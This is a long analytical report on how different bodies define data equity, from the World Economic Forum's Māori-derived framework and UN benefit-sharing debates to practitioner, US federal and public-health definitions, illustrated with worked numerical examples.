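In June the council wrote about a person's ability to control the use of their own data by opting in or out. By September it had extended this to communities. If 20 people in a village of 200 refused to let a researcher use their medical records, the other 180 records would still reveal roughly how common a disease is in the village, so opting out would do little to protect the 20 from any stigma. A collective veto would protect them, but it would overrule up to 180 people who were willing. The council does not explain how a community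 would opt out or who would speak for it.

The World Economic Forum describes the best-known earlier definition, the four-facet scheme of Jagadish and colleagues, as the social concept of fairness applied to computer science and machine learning. This description is too narrow. Jagadish and colleagues call equity "a much richer concept" than a mathematical fairness constraint can capture, and they mention fairness in machine learning only as the main way computer scientists had so far tried to put equity into practice. The council was still right that the earlier scheme left things out, above all who gains from the data.

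### The Māori model behind the ten characteristics

The council meant the September white paper to help organisations act on the definition. It contains ten characteristics in three groups (data, purpose and people), each with a list of questions and suggested actions. The structure comes from Te Mana o te Raraunga, a model for deciding how others may use data about Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand.

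*He Matapihi ki te Mana Raraunga*, by Hudson, Anderson and colleagues, is mainly about the secondary use of data. People have usually agreed to the first use of their data, but often not to later linking and sharing. If a dataset's importance is in doubt, the first step in the model is to test whether it is a *taonga*, or treasured thing, based on whether it comes from a Māori source, could support Māori aspirations and has several uses. Ten questions about the data, their use and their users then help rate the dataset's sensitivity and value as high, medium or low.

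The rating helps decide who governs the data. Highly sensitive or valuable data would probably need Māori control or a partnership. For example, a tribal health study that a university wants to link to prison records would surely rate high. For data with a middle rating, it might be enough to consult Māori or tell them how the data will be used, and data with a low rating could go into the public domain.

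The table below gives one of the Forum's questions for each characteristic next to the original question, both in shortened form.

| Group | Characteristic (Māori concept) | Question in the Māori model | One of the Forum's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Sensitivity (*tapu*) | How sensitive are the data? | What harm could their use cause? |
| Data | Accessibility (*noa*) | How accessible should they be? | Do data subjects know about the data and take part in collection? |
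| Purpose | Value (*tika*) | How does this use add value to the community? | Who decides the value, and who obtains it? |
| Purpose | Trust (*pono*) | Will the community support this use? | How transparent are the practices and policies? |
| Purpose | Originality (*mauri*) | How unique are the data? | Can someone trace their origin and usage rights? |
| Purpose | Application (*wairua*) | Is this use in the spirit of the original one? | Do the data suit their intended purpose? |
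| People | Relationship (*whakapapa*) | Does the user have an existing relationship with the data? | Who has the right to use the data, and how? |
| People | Expertise (*pukenga*) | Can the user handle the data in a culturally appropriate way? | Has the team consulted the cultures and societies affected? |
| People | Accountability (*kaitiaki*) | Will the data be safe from inappropriate use? | Who has decision-making power over the data? |
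| People | Responsibility (*wānanga*) | Does the institution have the infrastructure for appropriate use? | Which laws and standards apply? |

The names are almost identical, except that "authority" became "accountability". The change under trust matters more. In the Māori model, trust depends on whether the community will support the use. The Forum's questions under trust cover transparency, bias, explanation, accuracy and control, and an organisation could answer all of them well even if the community objected. The white paper includes community approval as a suggested action under accountability instead.

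The council also left out the rating, which linked the answers to who gets to decide. In New Zealand that link may have a legal basis. Under the Treaty of Waitangi, signed in 1840 by Māori chiefs and the British Crown, the Crown must actively protect *taonga* and consult Māori about them. The tribunal that hears claims under the treaty had not specifically considered whether data can be *taonga*, according to a legal analysis that Hudson and colleagues cite. If data do qualify, the treaty makes the Crown responsible for protecting them, whereas the Forum's version doesn't assign that duty to anyone.

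New Zealand's statistics agency, Stats NZ, uses the same ten concepts in *Ngā Tikanga Paihere* (2020), a guide it developed with Hudson in 2018 for researchers who want access to linked government records. Staff check applications against the ten concepts and the Five Safes, a framework for managing research access that covers safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. To satisfy *pono*, for example, a researcher might submit letters of support from community leaders and acknowledge any opposition. Recommendations for approval go to the head of the agency. Stats NZ limits what it shares from a register of rugby players because someone might recognise a famous player.

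The World Economic Forum treats the Māori model's fit with the Five Safes as a sign that the model can work beyond its original setting. It also notes that the Five Safes agree with the CARE principles, a set of standards for governing Indigenous data. Both arguments are reasonable for decisions about sharing data, which the Māori model and the Five Safes were designed for, but they are less convincing for the rest of the data life cycle, which the Forum also wants the framework to cover. To cover these stages, the council added a separate list of questions for each one. One of the first is whether collecting the data is necessary, which the four facets presuppose.

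### Gender data in Boston

One of the white paper's six case studies examines how the City of Boston asks residents for their gender. A form that offers only "male" and "female" misrepresents some people, which is the example Jagadish and colleagues use for feature equity. More options would let more people answer accurately, but an honest answer can put a person at risk if the wrong people see it, and the question alone may discourage people from applying for a service. The city worked with members of the local LGBTQ+ community on guidelines for its officials.

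The World Economic Forum's suggested actions for the input stage begin with setting clear criteria for when to collect gender data, and it recommends removing gender from processes where appropriate. A library probably doesn't need to know a borrower's gender, but a health service checking whether transgender residents receive worse care does, and it would have to offer suitable answer options and protect the replies.

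Another problem arises when records move between systems. If a city form has a non-binary option and the state system accepts only two values, a clerk has to leave the field blank or choose an answer the resident did not give. The city's and state's figures will then disagree. Boston can't solve this alone, but it can apply its standards across its own services and to outside companies that manage its data, as the case study suggests. Good security matters throughout because a leak of more accurate records could do more harm.

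The case deals well with the question of whether the table should have that column at all, which is easy to overlook when data is described as rows and columns. It is weaker as evidence for the framework. Boston's guidelines date from 2023, before the framework existed, so the council was applying the framework's categories to work already under way. The white paper does not report how many forms changed or whether residents found the new ones better. The other cases have similar limits. Google Maps, for example, began showing Indigenous lands in Canada in 2017, also before the framework existed, after seven years of collaboration with Indigenous communities.

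### Questions without a pass mark

The World Economic Forum calls the ten characteristics a "framework for inquiry", meant to start conversations and self-assessment inside organisations. They come with no thresholds or metrics because the council holds that ethical problems with data depend on context, and it did not want to prescribe a single solution for everyone. The Boston case supports this, since no fixed threshold could determine when a city should ask about gender.

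The council justified a shared definition partly by saying that organisations lacked a clear benchmark. In *A framework for advancing data equity in a digital world*, Stonier, Woodman and colleagues wrote that a harmonised definition would help to measure "tangible progress". But the framework gives organisations little to measure with. One of its questions is whether a dataset is of sufficient size and scale. Two health departments could look at the same table, with five older uninsured people from one neighbourhood, and give different answers while both following the framework.

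An organisation can use its own measure, such as the coverage check with its threshold of 30 rows. Some of the suggested actions require one. For example, the council recommends "rigorous benchmarking against equitable datasets", but a team needs a test of equity to identify those datasets. In the case on lending, the council suggests making sure that businesses owned by women receive "a percentage of loans" but does not specify the percentage.

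The white paper lists recommendations for companies, academics, governments, statistical offices, civil society, communities and the general public. Companies should carry out ethical impact assessments and let users audit data about themselves, and governments should recognise Indigenous data sovereignty. But none of the lists includes benefit-sharing, the main new idea in the definition. Under accountability, the council suggests developing frameworks for sharing benefits with data subjects but doesn't say who should develop them. The council says the lists are not exhaustive, but benefit-sharing is a large omission. The paper also advises both companies and communities to "adapt to the evolving landscape of creativity and IP", although a company that trains models and a village whose songs it uses are in very different positions.

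The Forum's questions have no numerical pass mark, but the lack of an outside reviewer might matter more. Stats NZ uses the same ten concepts, also without a pass mark, but researchers need its approval to get the data, so it reads their answers and can turn down an application. A company that answers the Forum's questions about its own product can ignore its own answers.

### What happened after 2024

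The Forum did not renew the data equity council under that name. The closest match in its *2025-2026 Term of Global Future Councils*, a list of planned groups, is a council on "data frontiers". Its remit was mainly synthetic data (data that software generates to imitate real records), but its aims still included equitable data and fair benefit-sharing. Woodman stayed on as a co-chair, and Hudson and four other members of the old council also joined.

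*Synthetic Data* (2025), the first paper from the World Economic Forum's new council, uses neither the six equities nor the ten characteristics. It cites the 2024 white paper once, in an endnote on lending to women. The earlier work was relevant, because the 2024 white paper had suggested synthetic data as a remedy where lenders have no records for women. The 2025 paper warns that synthetic data from biased sources can worsen inequalities, especially if the under-represented groups have no say in producing the data. For example, a bank that generates synthetic records of female borrowers from a history of unfair refusals could train its model to refuse more women.

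The page for the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Data Frontiers* still lists the 2024 white paper, but gives no revised definition and names no organisation that has adopted the framework. The council's most recent paper, from September 2026, is about data sovereignty. Its summary calls the concept contested because governments, individuals, Indigenous groups and companies define it differently. The old council had made much the same complaint about data equity.

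## United Nations bodies and official statistics: a fair share of the benefits of data

The World Economic Forum lists a share in the value of data as one of six kinds of data equity. Several United Nations bodies, and organisations that speak for developing countries at the UN, focus mainly on how that value is shared, both within and between countries.

Suppose 100,000 farmers in a poor country enter their soil and harvest records in a free phone app. The foreign firm behind the app pools the records and sells a harvest forecast for $20 a year. The forecast is worth $50 a year to any farmer who buys it, but only 30,000 can afford it. Each year the firm collects $600,000, and the buyers gain $900,000 after paying for the forecast. The dataset would pass a coverage check, because it includes every farmer. The complaint is that 70,000 of them supplied data and get nothing, while the $600,000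 leaves the country. No farmer is worse off than before the app, so the dispute is about how the benefits are shared.

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, makes a similar complaint in *Inputs to UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance at All Levels* (2026). It describes a "data value gap" when private companies process raw data and sell it as expensive services, while the people who supplied the data get nothing back. Its example is health records from a whole population, which can be valuable to drug companies even if the patients see no direct benefit.

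Few poor countries could easily build such services themselves. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET, 2026) puts Africa's share of the world's data centre capacity at well under 1%, in a submission for a UN panel in November 2026. It also cites 2025 figures showing 2.2 billion people offline, 96% of them in low- and middle-income countries. Internet use was 58% in rural areas and 85% in urban ones, and 280 million more men than women were online. People who are offline leave fewer records in digital services, so they are underrepresented when officials use those records to plan.

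### Value, trust and equity

The UN Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of UN organisations, set three goals for the whole data life cycle in its *Proposed normative foundations for international data governance* (2025). Value means getting the most out of data through more responsible use and reuse, including across borders. Trust means protecting people from the harm that misuse of data can do. Equity means an "equitable distribution of benefits" from the wider use of data. Where the data are personal, organisations should also "engage in efforts" to return benefits to the people the data describe, a requirement they could meet even if those efforts failed.

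The board then gives four principles for reaching equity. Here they are next to the farming example:

| Principle | What the board wants | What it might mean for the farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Digital self-determination | People and communities control their personal data and its uses | They can see, correct and delete their records, and refuse new uses |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Less bias and "data poverty", more disaggregation, and a fair spread of benefits and risks | The 70,000 who cannot afford the forecast get something in return |
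| People-centred | People take part in decisions, through meaningful consultation | They have a say in what the firm forecasts and what it charges |
| Data stewardship | Skilled and funded staff look after data for the public good | Someone keeps the records usable if the firm closes the app |

Only the fairness principle deals directly with who gets the benefits. The rest concern control, participation and upkeep, although control can lead to benefits, because farmers who can withdraw their records can bargain over the price. The goals can also conflict. If 60,000 farmers withdrew, the forecast would probably become less accurate for everyone who still used it. The board wants a balance between individual and collective needs, and control "where appropriate", but leaves others to decide where control is appropriate.

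The board does not present its goals as universally agreed, and it thinks reaching such agreement would take much wider consultation. It also wants the goals to be followed by practical guidance, with provisions on monitoring, enforcement and redress.

Official statisticians also worry that private firms now produce much of the data that would help them describe a country. In *Data equity and official statistics in the age of private sector data*, the statistician Pietro Gennari defines data equity as "fair and inclusive access, use, and distribution of data" so that all sections of society benefit, whatever their wealth, race or location. His definition focuses on distributing the data, whereas the board's focuses on distributing the benefits. Suppose the firm gave its farming records to the national statistics office, which used them to plan food aid. That would go a long way towards equity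 as Gennari defines it, even though the firm would still collect its $600,000. The firm's income still matters somewhat, because Gennari also wants to prevent data from disproportionately benefiting any one group, but he puts opening up the data first.

### The Global Digital Compact and its working group

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital cooperation. One of its five objectives is "responsible, equitable, and interoperable" data governance. (Interoperable systems can exchange data and work together. The term applies to laws as well as software.) According to Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance*, the Compact asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) to set up a working group and encouraged the group to make recommendations towards "equitable and interoperable" arrangements.

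The request does not define "equitable", and its wording is weakest on benefits. The recommendations "may include" proposals on interoperability and options for data flows, but only "considerations" on sharing the benefits of data. A draft of the group's terms of reference from the CSTD (2025) would have required a report with "detailed proposals" for equitable benefit-sharing mechanisms. At their first meeting, in May 2025, the members decided to discuss the terms from scratch. The version they approved in July only refers back to the paragraph in the Compact, so it no longer requires detailed proposals.

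The group has 27 governments and 27 members from business, civil society, universities and the technical community. At that first meeting the United States argued that data governance is a matter for each state, and that the group should share information and build capacity instead of writing universal principles. It also opposed any reference to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil and others wanted to keep the Compact's language on those goals and on equity. Members also disagreed about how to record competing views. They settled on a rule that the group works by consensus, and when it can't reach consensus, the chair describes the competing views in a note without calling any of them the majority or minority view.

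The Compact set the 81st session of the General Assembly, which opened in September 2026 and runs into 2027, as the deadline for the working group's progress report. Members were due to discuss a first draft in June, according to UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body. UNCTAD's notice for the November meeting, *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, still describes the meeting as part of preparing the report, but the group may still meet the deadline.

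By autumn 2025 the members had agreed mostly on procedure. They had made benefit-sharing one of four strands of work, led jointly by Brazil and a consultant from the business members. The secretariat's summary of 23 submissions on the subject covered social, cultural and environmental benefits and people's rights as well as money. It also identified a need for research into how the gains from data-driven innovation are spread. The submissions were opinions, and the summary did not settle whether anyone should have to share benefits, or with whom.

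The Global Digital Compact is due for review in 2027. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that standards reflect the assumptions of the people who write them, while others bear the burden of adapting. If so, rules on data exchange can disadvantage a poor country even when they contain nothing about money.

### Free flows or a share of the gains

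The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, gives priority to open data flows. ICC (2025) argued that restrictions on moving data across borders can have unintended consequences, especially for small firms and global supply chains, and that limits for privacy or security should be transparent, proportionate and non-discriminatory. *Why a cross-track approach is necessary* (Gurumurthy, 2026) summarises a similar submission from Canada, which seeks binding trade agreements against restrictions on data flows, with room for legitimate public policy. Canada was also among the countries that defended the Compact's language on equity, so a government can support both open data flows and equity.

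Anita Gurumurthy, a member of the working group, runs IT for Change, an Indian non-profit that takes the opposite view of trade agreements. It argues that data come from collective activity and gain their value when someone combines them. Privacy and consent laws protect each farmer individually, but they leave the value of the pooled records with the firm that pooled them. IT for Change therefore wants collective rights in data, which Gurumurthy takes to include participation, representation and benefit-sharing. It also wants narrower trade secret protection for datasets and defends rules that keep some data inside a country as a legitimate way to develop local industry.

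The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The ICC calls the choice between data flows and national control a false one, and Gurumurthy accepts that data will cross borders but argues about the conditions. They disagree mainly about whether trade rules should limit a government's freedom to set those conditions.

Supporters of open flows often cite projections of total economic growth. Suppose open flows raise income by $95 million in a rich country and $5 million in a poor one. Both gain, but Gurumurthy objects that the $100 million total does not show how the gains are split. The objection is sound, but it does not show that restrictions would help the poor country. If that country kept its data at home, it might build its own services and gain $8 million, or it might lack the data centres to do much with the data and gain $1 million. The second outcome looks more likely for much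 of Africa in the near future. Gurumurthy answers that countries need time to build capacity, and that a trade agreement signed now could deny them that time.

The South Centre makes the strongest demands about money. It wants the working group to consider compulsory benefit-sharing when companies transfer data across borders and profit from them. In April, South Centre (2026) asked for a separate UN dialogue on AI to discuss benefit-sharing in a way that protects developing countries' "sovereign rights over their data". It also worries that strict copyright could keep developing countries from datasets they need. Together, these positions would raise the price of poor countries' data and lower the price those countries pay for other people's data. This fits equity in the sense of adjusting treatment to need, though rich countries would probably object.

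Sovereign rights belong to states, and a state's gain may not reach the people the data describes. A 10% levy on the firm in the farming example would raise $60,000, or 60 cents for each farmer. The government might or might not spend that money on something useful to all of them. Governments can also be poor at sharing the data they already hold. At a consultation in Pretoria, participants told ODET that data scientists could not get basic public data such as urban plans. South African law forbids officials from making people justify a request for information, but participants said that officials regularly do so.

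### The traceability problem

Paying people according to what their data earned requires measuring those earnings, which ODET calls an unresolved problem. Much of the value appears only when people combine and reuse datasets, and by then it is hard to tell what each contributor added.

Some of the difficulty is that records are missing. The Brussels Times' *Open access or open extraction* describes how countries including Brazil, Namibia and South Africa shared the genetic sequences of pathogens, but no system recorded who downloaded them, which products they went into or whether any benefit came back. Data brokers, which collect, package and resell data, add to the difficulty. The South Centre considers it nearly impossible to track the consent attached to any one source once a broker has mixed it with others.

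Even perfect records would not settle how to divide the gain. Suppose three villages each supply 400 hours of recordings for a speech recognition program, which needs at least 1,000 hours of speech to work and earns $900,000 if it does. If any one village withdrew, only 800 hours would remain and the program would fail. Each village can therefore claim to have produced the whole $900,000, and their claims add up to $2.7 million.

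Now suppose each of the three villages supplies 600 hours, for a total of 1,800. If any one village withdrew, 1,200 hours would remain and the program would still work. Each village's recordings therefore seem to have added nothing, although the program would not exist without the villages. Real programs improve gradually as they get more data, with no sharp cut-off, but the same problem arises whenever contributions overlap or depend on each other.

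An equal split seems fair here because the villages are identical. For unequal contributors, economists use the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. It would give each village $300,000 in both cases. Calculating it requires knowing what the program would have earned with every possible combination of contributors. Three villages have 8 combinations, including the one with no villages, and 20 villages have more than a million.

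### Payment on access, fiduciaries and commons

Tracing is unnecessary when the benefit goes directly to the person the data describe. For example, the South Centre mentions small businesses whose records on digital payment platforms have served as a credit history, making loans easier to get.

Charging for data before it is pooled is a simple way to avoid having to work out later whose data produced what. Participants in Pretoria described a South African speech dataset that is free for African researchers, while other users pay a fee that funds the creation of more local data. They also discussed the Nwulite Obodo licence, written with community input for sharing African datasets (named "Nudu Open License" in ODET's text). ODET recommends a closer look at these approaches because they do not depend on tracing results back to particular data.

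The drawback is that someone has to set the price before anyone knows what the data are worth. If a company pays $5,000 for recordings and makes $10 million from them, it owes nothing more, but the community keeps the fee if the product fails. The people recorded may also get nothing personally, since the South African fee pays for more data.

Licences also need enforcing. A foreign company might, for instance, obtain a free copy through an African partner. In talks on sharing pathogen data, the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International called user registration essential if contracts are to secure the benefits (*IGWG 5*, 2026). Alternatively, governments could do the enforcing. In a brief for the working group, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data wants terms in place before or when data enter AI systems, because data can be difficult or impossible to remove from a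 trained model. It would also extend benefit-sharing to the workers who label the data, many of whom have short, low-paid contracts.

Individual farmers cannot negotiate a licence. Participants in Pretoria and at a similar consultation in Bangalore proposed a data fiduciary, a neutral go-between that would limit extraction and secure a fair return for those who provide data. A fiduciary acting for the 100,000 farmers might insist on a free forecast for everyone who supplied records. The firm would then lose its $600,000 and have to earn money another way, perhaps by selling forecasts to grain traders, or it might leave. To show why a fiduciary is needed, participants cited AI4Bharat, an Indian language project that, in their view, had benefited greatly from public language data without giving equal value back. Since the project is Indian, the complaint cannot be only about rich countries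 taking from poor ones. A fiduciary would need funding and some way to stay neutral.

A data commons is a shared pool of data with agreed rules on who looks after it, who may use it and for what. ODET sees commons as a partial answer to the tracing problem, because contributors can receive a collective benefit instead of individual shares. Gurumurthy is wary of commons that are open to all and wants conditions on reuse, because the companies with the most computing power can benefit most from open access.

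In Malawi, the benefit is an emergency service. Conventional reporting systems are designed for people who can read, own a smartphone and speak a dominant language. This excludes a large share of the rural population, so their emergencies never appear in the data that officials use to allocate resources. The Malawi Voice Data Commons runs a free phone line that works on basic mobile phones. Locally trained speech recognition software transcribes each spoken report, and the system sends it to responders in the district.

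The software needed training data that barely existed, so the project first had to collect and standardise thousands of voice recordings in places with poor connections. It keeps these recordings separate from the emergency reports, which it typically deletes after use to protect callers' privacy. People can use the phone line whether or not they contributed a recording, so nobody has to calculate what each recording was worth. ODET describes how the service works but gives no figures on how many people it has helped or how quickly. The service has run on grants so far, and ODET's main concern is whether it can become a permanent part of the country's infrastructure.

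## Definitions used by practitioners, public agencies and health researchers

Analysts, social service agencies and epidemiologists tend to define data equity in terms of the decisions their own work requires. They handle the records themselves, which the people who negotiate over the gains from data seldom do.

### We All Count and the team's own goals

Under the We All Count framework, each team decides what equity means. Uddurhally explains in *Making Equity a Daily Practice* that data equity in this framework is not meant to serve one particular group. For each project, the team sets its own goals and chooses whose lived experience to put first, then checks its work against those goals at seven stages: funding, motivation, project design, data collection, analysis, interpretation and communication.

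The checklist *The First 99 Data Equity Choices* has questions for every stage of a data project, and 43 of the 99 come before data collection. Many of these concern money and power, such as who will profit from the data and who picks the methodology. A team using the checklist asks whether it made each choice intentionally, then whether it did so transparently, and then whether the choice fits its equity goals. The order matters because a team can't compare a choice with its goals if it never noticed making the choice.

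In Emory's *Incorporating Equity Throughout the Data Life Cycle* (2021), a webinar for public health staff, We All Count founder Heather Krause showed how such choices change results. Question 64 on the checklist is how to weight averages, and her example is a school with three classes of 3, 6 and 9 pupils. If the three teachers each report their class size, the average is 6. If all 18 pupils report theirs, the answers total 126 and the average is 7, because more pupils are in the bigger classes. Both figures are correct, but a head teacher planning staff may want the first and a parent the second.

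Average household size also depends on whether the average is taken across households or people. If nine people share one home and a tenth lives alone, the average household has 5 people, but the average person lives in a household of 8.2, as Pew Research Center's *The 'class size paradox'* calculates. Pew reported a study of living arrangements from the individual's point of view, so its results differed from those of organisations that count households.

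Question 65 is about how finely to break down results. A government wanted to know whether a project to raise incomes had worked, and found that average monthly income had risen from $800 to $1,300. Krause's team then split the same data by zip code and found that income had doubled in one area and had not changed in another. The figures below fit what Krause reports if the three areas are the same size.

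| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | $900 | $1,800 |
| Area 2 | $800 | $1,400 |
| Area 3 | $700 | $700 |
| Average | $800 | $1,300 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | $200 | $1,100 |

The project raised the average but did badly at reducing inequality, so whether it succeeded depends on which was the goal. The average does not reflect the lives of residents of Area 3, though their data helped to produce it.

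Question 72 is about how to control for variables. Krause worked on a program that trained women to get more milk from their cows. Suppose a woman got 10 litres from 10 hours of dairy work a week before the training, and 20 litres from 19 hours after it. Her milk doubled, but she got only about 5% more per hour. An analyst can treat working time as a confounder (a background difference between women that might distort the comparison) and credit the training with the whole doubling. The analyst can also treat it as a mediator (something the training itself changed) and separate the effect of longer hours from the effect of better technique.

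Krause's team ran the first model and found that the amount of milk had doubled. Then they learned that the women disliked the program, which took up their time with classes and nearly doubled their daily work. The second model showed only a slight gain. Krause prefers it because it reflects the women's experience. But the models measure different things, and a woman who had hours to spare and needed the milk might care more about the first.

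### Racial equity in linked public records

Actionable Intelligence for Social Policy (AISP), the University of Pennsylvania group behind the 2020 toolkit, specifies a goal, which We All Count does not. AISP's *A Toolkit for Centering Racial Equity Throughout Data Integration* (2025) defines racial equity as "a process of eliminating racial disparities and improving outcomes for everyone". This means continually changing policies and practices, and prioritizing measurable change in the lives of people of color.

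AISP works with administrative data, the records that agencies create while running their programs, such as school attendance or housing applications. Integration means linking records about the same person across agencies, often by name, date of birth and Social Security number. AISP focuses on race because government programs often helped create the inequalities that now appear in their records. People of color and people in poverty are also often overrepresented in these records, much as residents of heavily patrolled districts are in police records.

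Before linking data, agencies should assess whether they are ready, whether the public accepts the use (AISP calls this "social license"), who will share in decisions, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. They should then consider racial equity at six stages: planning, collection, access, analysis, the use of algorithms and AI, and reporting. *A Framework for Centering Racial Equity Throughout the Administrative Data Life Cycle*, an article on the earlier work, describes how a 15-person workgroup compiled positive and problematic practices for each stage.

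For example, a county might want to link school and child welfare records to find children who often miss class. AISP would require the county to have a purpose it can act on. If the county has no money for buses or tutors, linking the records would expose families to scrutiny without helping them. AISP also cites Ruha Benjamin's warning that seeking more data can stop people from acting on what they already know. Most definitions of data equity, by contrast, treat missing data as the more pressing problem.

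### "Equitable data" in the US government

The federal government's approach to data equity started from the problem of missing data. On his first day in office, President Biden signed the White House's *Advancing Racial Equity and Support for Underserved Communities Through the Federal Government* (2021), Executive Order 13985. It defined equity as "consistent and systematic fair, just, and impartial treatment of all individuals", including people in communities that had been denied such treatment. Its examples extended beyond race to religious minorities, LGBTQ+ people, people with disabilities, rural residents and people in persistent poverty.

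Biden's order noted that many federal datasets had no breakdown by race, gender, disability, income or veteran status, which made equity hard to measure. To fix this, it created the Equitable Data Working Group, led by the Chief Statistician and the Chief Technology Officer. The group published its recommendations in April 2022. It wanted agencies to:

- make disaggregated data the norm while protecting privacy
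- make better use of data they already held
- build the skills to assess equity
- work with other levels of government and with researchers
- account to the public for their progress

A Subcommittee on Equitable Data then took over the work, and a second order in February 2023 gave it a formal basis. In the National Science and Technology Council's *Progress on Implementation of the Recommendations of the Equitable Data Working Group* (2023), the subcommittee defines equitable data as data that allow "rigorous assessment" of whether government programs treat everyone fairly and show where targeted action would help underserved communities.

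Suppose a benefit reaches 6,000 of 10,000 eligible households. The overall rate of 60% does not show whether the program is fair to different groups. If the agency's data also show that the benefit reaches 5,400 of 8,000 households in one group (67.5%) and 600 of 2,000 in another (30%), they meet the federal definition because they reveal a possible unfairness. Data from a fair program would not meet the definition without such a breakdown.

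By March 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was revising the minimum standards for collecting race and ethnicity, and had published best practices for asking about sexual orientation and gender identity. The Departments of Agriculture and Energy had built dashboards to spot gaps in whom their programs served. Officials were also drafting standard terms for data-sharing agreements, so that one agency could break down its figures using data another had already collected. Sharing data this way saves people from answering the same questions twice, but AISP wants agencies to approach such linking with caution.

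Breaking data down by one trait at a time can mislead. Krause described a Canadian community that was deciding where to spend limited money on young people's mental health. Black youth looked most at risk in the figures by race, boys in the figures by gender, and young people who were not poor in the figures by income. When analysts combined the three traits, white boys in poverty had the highest risk, followed by Black girls in poverty. This can happen when the groups at highest risk are small. Krause also agreed with a questioner that young people in poverty may lack the support they need to recognise their distress and report it in a survey.

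In January 2025 President Trump revoked both of Biden's orders, which removed the subcommittee's formal basis and the instruction to agencies to measure equity. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, he also told OMB to end, as far as the law allowed, all equity action plans, equity programs and "equity-related" grants or contracts.

The revocation did not itself delete any data. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 still required agencies to keep inventories of their data, which the subcommittee had hoped to use for equity work. OMB's new race and ethnicity standards, finished in March 2024, were a separate directive. But early in 2025, federal health agencies took down web pages and datasets, largely to comply with a separate order, on gender. That February, in *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*, a federal judge ordered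 them to restore many of these.

The change also affected people outside the federal government. When AISP released its new toolkit in February 2025, it left out several contributors' names and anonymized some examples to protect people whom the work might put at risk. AISP, which is based at a university and funded mostly by philanthropy, kept its wording.

### Public health: a self-audit and five principles

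Wang and colleagues write that data equity aims at "fair and inclusive representation, collection, and use of data", to prevent biases that lead to invalid conclusions and decisions. Their glossary, however, repeats the World Economic Forum's much broader definition, which refers to human rights and dignity. A study that recruited well, measured accurately and reached valid conclusions, but gave its participants no say and no benefit, would do well on the first definition but poorly on the second.

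Their framework rests on eleven concepts. Six are common in computer science (fairness, accountability, transparency, ethics, privacy and confidentiality) and five in public health (selection bias, representativeness, generalizability, causality and information bias). Researchers use them to audit their own work in five phases:

| Phase | Examples of what the team checks |
|---|---|
| Study and sampling design | Do the eligibility rules reflect real-world conditions? Did community members help plan recruitment? |
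| Collection | Did the team reach and retain hard-to-reach groups? Are the measurements standardised? |
| Analysis | Did the team document its choice of model and account for confounders? |
| Interpretation | Did it state the limits of the results and report back to the communities the data came from? |
| Translation | Do the resulting policies or tools meet the needs of underserved groups? |

Wang and colleagues suggest using Cohen's kappa to detect information bias, meaning errors in how key variables are measured. Kappa measures how far two sources agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Suppose 15 of a clinic's 100 patients describe themselves as American Indian and 85 as white, but the clerk recorded 10 of the 15 as white and everyone else correctly. The records agree with the patients 90% of the time, even though two-thirds of the American Indian patients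 were misrecorded. Chance alone would produce 81.5% agreement, because both sources list mostly white patients, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815), or about 0.46.

Other concepts are harder to measure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that accountability has no universally agreed metric, and suggest proxies such as how quickly an organisation responds to an incident. But an organisation could respond quickly to every complaint and still reject them all. The audit's standards for measurement are therefore much stricter than its standards for conduct.

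The CDC Foundation, a non-profit that supports the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, puts more weight on who makes the decisions. Panneton, Hill and Smith, in *Principles for Using Public Health Data to Drive Equity*, set out five principles, here in shortened form:

1. Recognise the systemic, social and economic factors that affect health.
2. Use equity as a guide for language and action, which includes breaking data down and questioning assumptions.
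3. Include the communities concerned, so that they can adapt standard tools to their culture.
4. Agree with them on which questions the data should answer.
5. Help communities govern their own data.

Each principle applies from planning to dissemination. Researchers should, for instance, disclose possible future uses when they collect data, and define race as a social rather than a biological category. They should be ready to change a project significantly, or abandon it, if the community finds it unacceptable. Few of the other definitions give people outside the research team that much power over a project.

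Panneton and colleagues recognise that this has a drawback. If one county asks whether families ran out of food in the past month and another, at its residents' request, asks about the past year, results of 12% and 30% would not show which county is worse off. The researchers suggest that communities and health departments weigh this trade-off together, and point out that local priorities can still allow consistent definitions. A county could keep the standard question and add its own, although every extra question takes more of respondents' time.

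### A process, a property or a purpose

These definitions describe equity as a process, a property of data, or a purpose. For We All Count, AISP and the CDC Foundation, it is mainly a process that people follow. In the federal phrase "equitable data", it is a property of the data, and Wang and colleagues come close to this when they measure bias in a dataset. Equity is a purpose in Biden's order, which called for better data to find and correct unfair treatment, and also for AISP, which wants data to help end racial disparities.

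A project can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a health department consults residents at every stage of an asthma survey, but only 12 American Indian families reply, and 4 of them report a child with asthma. The process was good, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. Krause would still want the department to report the result and state its uncertainty clearly. In Krause's view, researchers who drop such a group as "not statistically significant" blame it for being small, when they chose a design that did not prioritize certainty about it. But with so few families, the department would also have to make sure that nobody could identify them.

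If the department bought a much larger dataset without consulting anyone, it would have better data but a worse process. If no one then paid for asthma care, the purpose would not be achieved with either dataset.

The definitions also differ in who sets the goal and what would count as failure:

| Definition | Who sets the goal | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| We All Count | The team | A choice the team did not notice, hid, or made against its own goals |
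| AISP | AISP, with communities sharing decisions | Linked data that leave racial disparities in place or worsen them |
| US federal government | The president and agencies | Data that cannot show whether a program treats people fairly |
| Wang and colleagues | Researchers | Bias that makes the conclusions invalid for some groups |
| CDC Foundation | Communities and researchers together | Data that do not reflect the community's priorities |

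We All Count's approach is the most open to the objection that organisations set their own test and so cannot fail it. A bank could declare that its priority is long-standing customers, work through all 99 questions deliberately and openly, and still approve a model that turns away most newcomers, including recent immigrants. Krause accepts that there is no certificate at the end, and calls equity "a process, not a binary state".

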